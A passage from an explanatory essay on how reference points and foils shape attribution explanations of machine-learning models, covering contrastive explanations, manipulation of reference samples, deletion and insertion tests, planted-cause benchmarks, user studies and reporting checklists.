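People learned significantly more from a contrast with the predicted answer than from the AI's reasons alone, and they did about equally well with either explanation while the AI was helping them (56% and 58% correct). This is good evidence that contrastive explanations can help people learn. The evidence that the foil has to be the right one is weaker, because the six-point advantage of a predicted foil over a random one was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually met some of the person's needs, whereas a random medical treatment would often be absurd.

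The participant's own answer did no better as a foil than the predicted one, even though it should be the perfect foil. This is possibly because participants who had already agreed with the AI received the ordinary explanation, with no contrast. Being asked to answer first also made participants feel less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than those who saw a predicted foil from the start.

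None of the explanations protected people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. In these cases the researchers had the AI suggest a popular wrong answer and contrast it with a less popular wrong answer, so the correct exercise was neither the suggestion nor the foil. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the foil is right and the AI is wrong, which is when a contrast could be most valuable. It also measured learning only immediately afterwards, on one task. The researchers used one formula to predict everyone's answer, although people's choices varied widely, so predictions tailored to each person might work better.

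Newer studies are encouraging but rely largely on self-reports. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, people preferred contrastive explanations only in some scenarios, but these explanations increased their trust and how well they thought they understood the system. The contrastive explanations were also much shorter than the full ones, and their median length didn't grow as the full explanations got longer. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system found it helpful to compare the proposed manoeuvre with alternatives, although the explanations seemed to increase their workload. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned, so self-reported understanding is weak evidence of actual understanding.

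Jönköping University's *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations* describes a project that aims to model what people expect and shape explanations accordingly, with clinicians and teachers as test cases.

### When the chooser has something to hide

In the cases so far, the person choosing the contrast has wanted to help. Miller notes that the explainer and the listener can have different goals. For instance, the explainer may want to be trusted while the listener wants to understand. A company that has to defend its model may choose flattering reference points, as in the moving-company example.

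*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) lists the choice of reference data among four things that let a company influence an explanation, along with the explanation method, its settings and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. The paper argues that these give a company enough freedom to produce explanations that nobody can successfully challenge, even if it makes no special effort to deceive a particular method.

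In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem with real data sets by explaining why a model gave different outcomes to different groups. Without changing the model, they chose which cases went into the reference sample and reduced the attribution to a sensitive feature, such as sex, by up to 90%, which would turn an attribution of 0.20 into 0.02. If the total difference stayed about the same, completeness would shift the missing credit to other features, which might look harmless.

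Disclosing the references would expose the moving company, but it did not reveal the manipulation by Laberge and colleagues. An auditor would be safer drawing the references herself from the full data. Alternatively, a regulator could set the selection method before anyone sees the results, as American credit rules partly do.

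## How can one tell whether a reference point was well chosen?

A regulator who wants to fix the selection method in advance needs a way to tell good methods from bad ones. The usual check is to remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. But removing a feature means replacing it with some other value, which is itself a reference point, so the test can favour explanations that use the same one.

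*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that, for text models, a test that deletes one word and measures the change in output does exactly what the simplest attribution method does. A good result then shows only that the two methods agree, not that either is right about the model.

### Deletion and insertion scores

The most popular tests of this kind are the deletion and insertion scores. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest, out of $n$, and let $b$ be the test's baseline. The deletion score is the average output as baseline values replace the features one after another, starting with the top-ranked one. The insertion score starts from the baseline and restores the actual values in the same order:

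$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(b_{T_k};\, x_{N \setminus T_k}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_{T_k};\, b_{N \setminus T_k})$$

A lower deletion score is better because it means the output fell quickly, and a higher insertion score is better because it means the output recovered quickly.

Suppose a pump's warning score is the sum of its temperature points and its vibration points. Today it has 8 for temperature and 6 for vibration, for a score of 14. This pump always runs hot, averaging 7 for temperature and 1 for vibration. With zeros as the reference, temperature ranks first because it receives 8 points and vibration receives 6. Using the pump's averages instead puts vibration first, with 5 points to temperature's 1.

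| Test's baseline | Explanation's reference | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Zeros | 3 | 11 |
| Zeros | Averages | 4 | 10 |
| Averages | Zeros | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Averages | Averages | 8.5 | 13.5 |

Each explanation wins when the test uses its own reference. This happens in any model that is a weighted sum. Replacing feature $i$ lowers the output by $a_i = w_i(x_i - b_i)$, which is also the feature's attribution with $b$ as the reference. If the explanation ranks the features in the order $u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_n$, the deletion score works out as

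$$f(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (n - j + 1)\, a_{u_j}$$

The top-ranked feature counts $n$ times, the next $n-1$ times, and so on, so the best order puts the largest $a_i$ first. An explanation that uses the same reference as the test always has that order. Neither explanation of the pump is wrong. Someone who wants to know why today's score is higher than usual needs the one based on averages, but the test with zeros would rate it lower.

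### Eleven baselines for the same test

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) scored more than 15 attribution methods for networks that classify photographs. They used over 2,000 photographs and replaced pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled pixels and several other substitutes. The ranking of the methods under the deletion score depended heavily on the replacement.

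With the insertion score, the order of the methods changed much less across 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations on the same network, ResNet-50. But the insertion test begins with an image made entirely of baseline, and about 80% of the score came from out-of-distribution images. Picard and colleagues conclude that the test mostly favours methods that bring the network back to familiar images quickly. The deletion test starts from a real photograph, and about 80% of its score came from images that still resembled real ones. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting order still depended on the baseline.

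They also prove a result for linear models. When the test replaces features with zeros, the best methods rank features by weight times value, as integrated gradients with a zero reference does. They state that when the test adds random noise instead, the best methods rank features by weight alone. This second result seems to have the wrong sign. Their noise is always positive, so adding it to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, and the reverse order would get a better deletion score. Their broader conclusion still holds, as the pump's warning score shows.

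The proposed baseline has to remove information without producing images that are strange to the network. Filling the gaps with a generative model doesn't meet this requirement. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the generator will replace the snow with more snow, and the network's output for "husky" won't fall. The proposed method instead searches for an image that sets every activation in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, so that the image contains no information for that network. The resulting images look very different from one network to the next.

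This baseline offered a better compromise between removing information and staying close to familiar images than the existing ones did. But an explanation that used the same image as its reference would presumably still have the usual advantage, so the evaluation is still circular. Nobody knew the correct explanations of these photographs either, so the experiment can't show that the new baseline identifies better explanations.

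The freedom to choose a baseline also makes it easy to choose which explanation method scores best. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested explanations of a network that reads handwritten digits. When noise replaced the pixels, plain gradients came first with a score of 20.23, and a method called LRP came last with 25.19 (lower is better). With blurring instead, LRP came first with 19.31 and gradients scored 22.96. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could report either without raising suspicion.

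Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking methods across many settings instead of one. This makes manipulation harder, but the average can include baselines that don't suit anyone's question. Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of baseline than others. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) compared the scores each test gave with different baselines. On a scale where 1 means the same order, agreement stayed above 0.85 for one test but sometimes fell below 0.2 for others.

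### How a benchmark settles on zero

A benchmark has to choose a baseline to produce a ranking. In *BEExAI*, Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) present software that computes nine measures of explanation quality for eight attribution methods, and report results on more than 50 tabular data sets. They list random values, a record with a different label, the most distant record, zeros, means and medians as possible baselines. They choose zeros because multiplying zeros by a network's weights tends to give a prediction near zero.

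That reason is weak for much of their own benchmark. Half of the comparison concerns XGBoost, which combines decision trees and doesn't multiply its inputs by weights. They also rescaled every feature according to its rank in the data. Depending on the rescaling tool's settings, zero then stands for either the lowest value or the median, which are very different references. When the task was to predict a quantity, they rescaled the outcomes to run from 0 to 1, so a prediction near zero is close to the lowest outcome in the data rather than neutral.

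For neural networks, a sampling version of the Shapley value ranked first on four measures of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what the model does, in over 59% of the comparisons. It is unknown whether this method would also have ranked first with medians as the baseline. Sithakoul and colleagues call for more research on how the baseline affects such results.

### Tests with a known answer

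One can check an explanation without removing features by comparing it with an answer known in advance. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests having people mark the exact features that make a case anomalous, such as the damaged area of a photograph. Sipple and Youssef's technicians did this for faulty equipment, but such labels are scarce. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) noted that benchmarks for anomaly detection lack both correct explanations and analysts who could supply them.

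Experts' labels also describe the fault, while an explanation is supposed to describe the model. Sarpong and Commey warn that an explanation can match experts' labels perfectly even if the model relied on something else. A label can also depend on an unstated reference point. A technician who knew the pump was set to full load would mark the low flow, while one who thought it was idling would mark the high power.

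Planting a cause in the data gives more control. Bastings and colleagues planted words in film reviews, then trained one copy of a model on the altered data and another on the original data. To check that the first copy had learned to rely on the planted words, they gave both copies a test set in which those words determined every label. The first copy was right almost every time and the second only half the time. An explanation of the first copy should therefore rank the planted words highest.

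The table shows how often integrated gradients ranked planted words highest for BERT. When two words were planted, the score is the share of them that ranked in the top two.

| Planted cause | Zeros | Masks | Padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in a short text | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| One word in a long review | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Two words in a certain order, short text | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
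| Two words in a certain order, long review | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Padding was the best reference in the first row and the worst in the other three. Masks were the best reference overall, but the size of the gradient at the review itself scored at least 0.96 in all four rows without needing a reference. With an older type of network, all three references found the single word at least 99% of the time. Each result comes from a single training run.

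Testing with a planted word gives better evidence against a reference than for one. If the word determines the label, it should show up under any sensible contrast, so a reference that hides it was poorly chosen. But we can't use the test to decide whether "very bad" or "not good" is the better contrast for "not bad", because both would reveal a planted word.

Tests with planted anomalies also favour references close to the original case. In *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019), researchers raised one feature of a car to the highest value in the test set. When they raised the weight, the detector's error was largest for engine size, which counts as a mistake because they had altered only the weight. But the car could also be described as having too small an engine for its weight. Weight is the right answer only if the reference is the same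 car before the change. Takeishi and Kawahara's artificial anomalies probably favoured close references too.

Researchers can also use known answers to check the removal tests. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses networks built so that researchers know which pixels matter. The removal tests agreed much less with the correct answer when removing pixels created inputs unlike the training data.

### What people do with the explanations

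The most direct test of usefulness is to give people a task. Opinions alone are weak evidence. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection in Banking Transactions* (2026), five audit and compliance professionals each rated explanations of 20 flagged transactions. They valued the explanations for providing wording to justify an audit finding, but an explanation with a badly chosen reference point could provide such wording just as easily.

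In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested both participants' opinions and their performance. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what replaces a missing feature. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets on maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit, with two models for each data set.

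For each case, participants saw the model's risk score. Except in a control condition, they also saw a chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. All eight versions used the same layout and computation, so only the replacement values differed.

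The last three columns of the table are odds ratios. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, while confidence and accuracy are relative to no explanation. A value of 1.5 means the odds were one and a half times as high.

| What replaces a missing feature | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
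| The average | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Any possible value, equally likely | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Values from one random record | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Each value from a separate random record | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Values that fit the known features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from an altered case with the other outcome | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
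| Values from records with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

As reference points, zeros had the best deletion score and records with chosen outputs had the best insertion score, but participants found both confusing. None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though several made people more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. They also found that people were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, contrary to the common assumption that shorter explanations are easier to use.

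The study is good evidence that deletion and insertion scores are a poor guide to what people find clear. It is weaker evidence that the reference makes no difference to accuracy, because the estimates are imprecise. An odds ratio of 1.19 with a standard error of 0.23 is compatible with both a modest harm and a substantial benefit.

The display may also have influenced the clarity ratings. The version rated clearest draws each value separately from that feature's distribution in the data, and participants saw those same distributions on screen, so they could see that 70 was a high age. Records with chosen outputs are the most obviously contrastive reference of the eight, but a reason such as "Age value of 70 is high" leaves out what the age is being compared with. Naming the reference might have made this version less confusing.

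### Four meanings of "well chosen"

These tests disagree partly because they measure different things. A reference can be well chosen in four ways:

- **It fits the question.** It has the foil as its output, and it represents the situation the user has in mind.
- **It is realistic.** It could occur, and so could the mixtures of reference and actual values that the method feeds to the model.
- **The explanation is stable.** Replacing the reference with a similar one gives nearly the same attributions.
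- **It helps the user.** People make better decisions, or learn more, with the explanation than without it.

The pump that draws full power but moves no more water than when it idles shows how these come apart. Its anomaly score is (power − flow)². If both readings of the reference equal $r$, the Shapley values are $1 - r$ for power and $r$ for flow, so small changes in the reference never change the explanation much. Suppose someone had set the pump to full load:

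| Reference | Fits the question | Realistic | Stable | Helps the mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle reading | No | Yes | Yes | No, it suggests checking the motor |
| Half load | No | No | Yes | No, it splits the blame equally |
| Full-load reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, it suggests a blockage |

Every reference passes the stability test, even one that leads the mechanic to the wrong part. "Very bad" and "not good" are both phrases people write, and both fit the question of why "not bad" is positive rather than negative. But switching the reference from "very bad" to "not good" moves all the credit from "not" to "bad". In the audit, the clearest explanations came from combining values from unrelated people, which can produce records that no real person could have. Takeishi and Kawahara's adapted values did best on the fraud records, but Tritscher and colleagues note that the search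 for them produces inputs outside the range of the training data.

The reference point must first fit the user's question, because an answer to a different question is wrong even if it is realistic and stable. A score computed from the model alone can't establish this fit, since the model has no record of what the user wanted to know. Establishing it requires the user's own words or outside evidence, such as the pump's control log. Instability isn't always a reason to reject a reference point, because the question may be too vague to have one answer.

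Usefulness is the hardest quality to measure, and few studies isolate the effect of the reference point. Buçinca and colleagues came close in their study of exercise recommendations, because two of their conditions differed only in whether the foil was random or predicted.

### What to report about the reference

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. One item covers the reference, including the number of samples if there are several. Others cover the exact output being explained, what counts as a feature, how the method represents a missing feature, and how many samples or steps it uses. Sarpong and Commey also ask for at least one measure of faithfulness, one of stability, and the result of at least one of two checks. The first tests whether the explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's weights, and the second tests whether it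 changes when the model is trained on shuffled labels.

Sarpong and Commey's own examples still have gaps. In one, the reference for a credit model is 1,000 records from the training data. This satisfies the checklist, but it would not explain to a refused applicant why the lender refused rather than approved the application. The other example gives an image classifier's insertion score as 0.74 without stating the baseline used in the test, although they warn elsewhere that such scores depend strongly on the baseline.

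A report should therefore also state the foil, the reason for choosing the reference, the result with another plausible reference, and the baseline of any test. For the pump, with invented readings, it might look like this:

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Output and foil | Anomaly score; why not normal at full load? |
| Reference | Power 1, flow 1; the nearest clearly normal reading at full load |
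| Reason for choosing it | The control log shows that someone had set the pump to full load |
| Scores | 1 for the alarm, 0 for the reference |
| Explanation | Flow 100%, power 0% |
| Similar references | Other full-load readings give flow 95–100% |
| A different question | Compared with idling, power gets 100% |
| Deletion test, if any | Replaces readings with their full-load values |

The mechanic doesn't need all of this during an alarm. "Flow is too low for full load" already names the fault and the comparison, and the remaining items can go in a log for whoever audits the detector.
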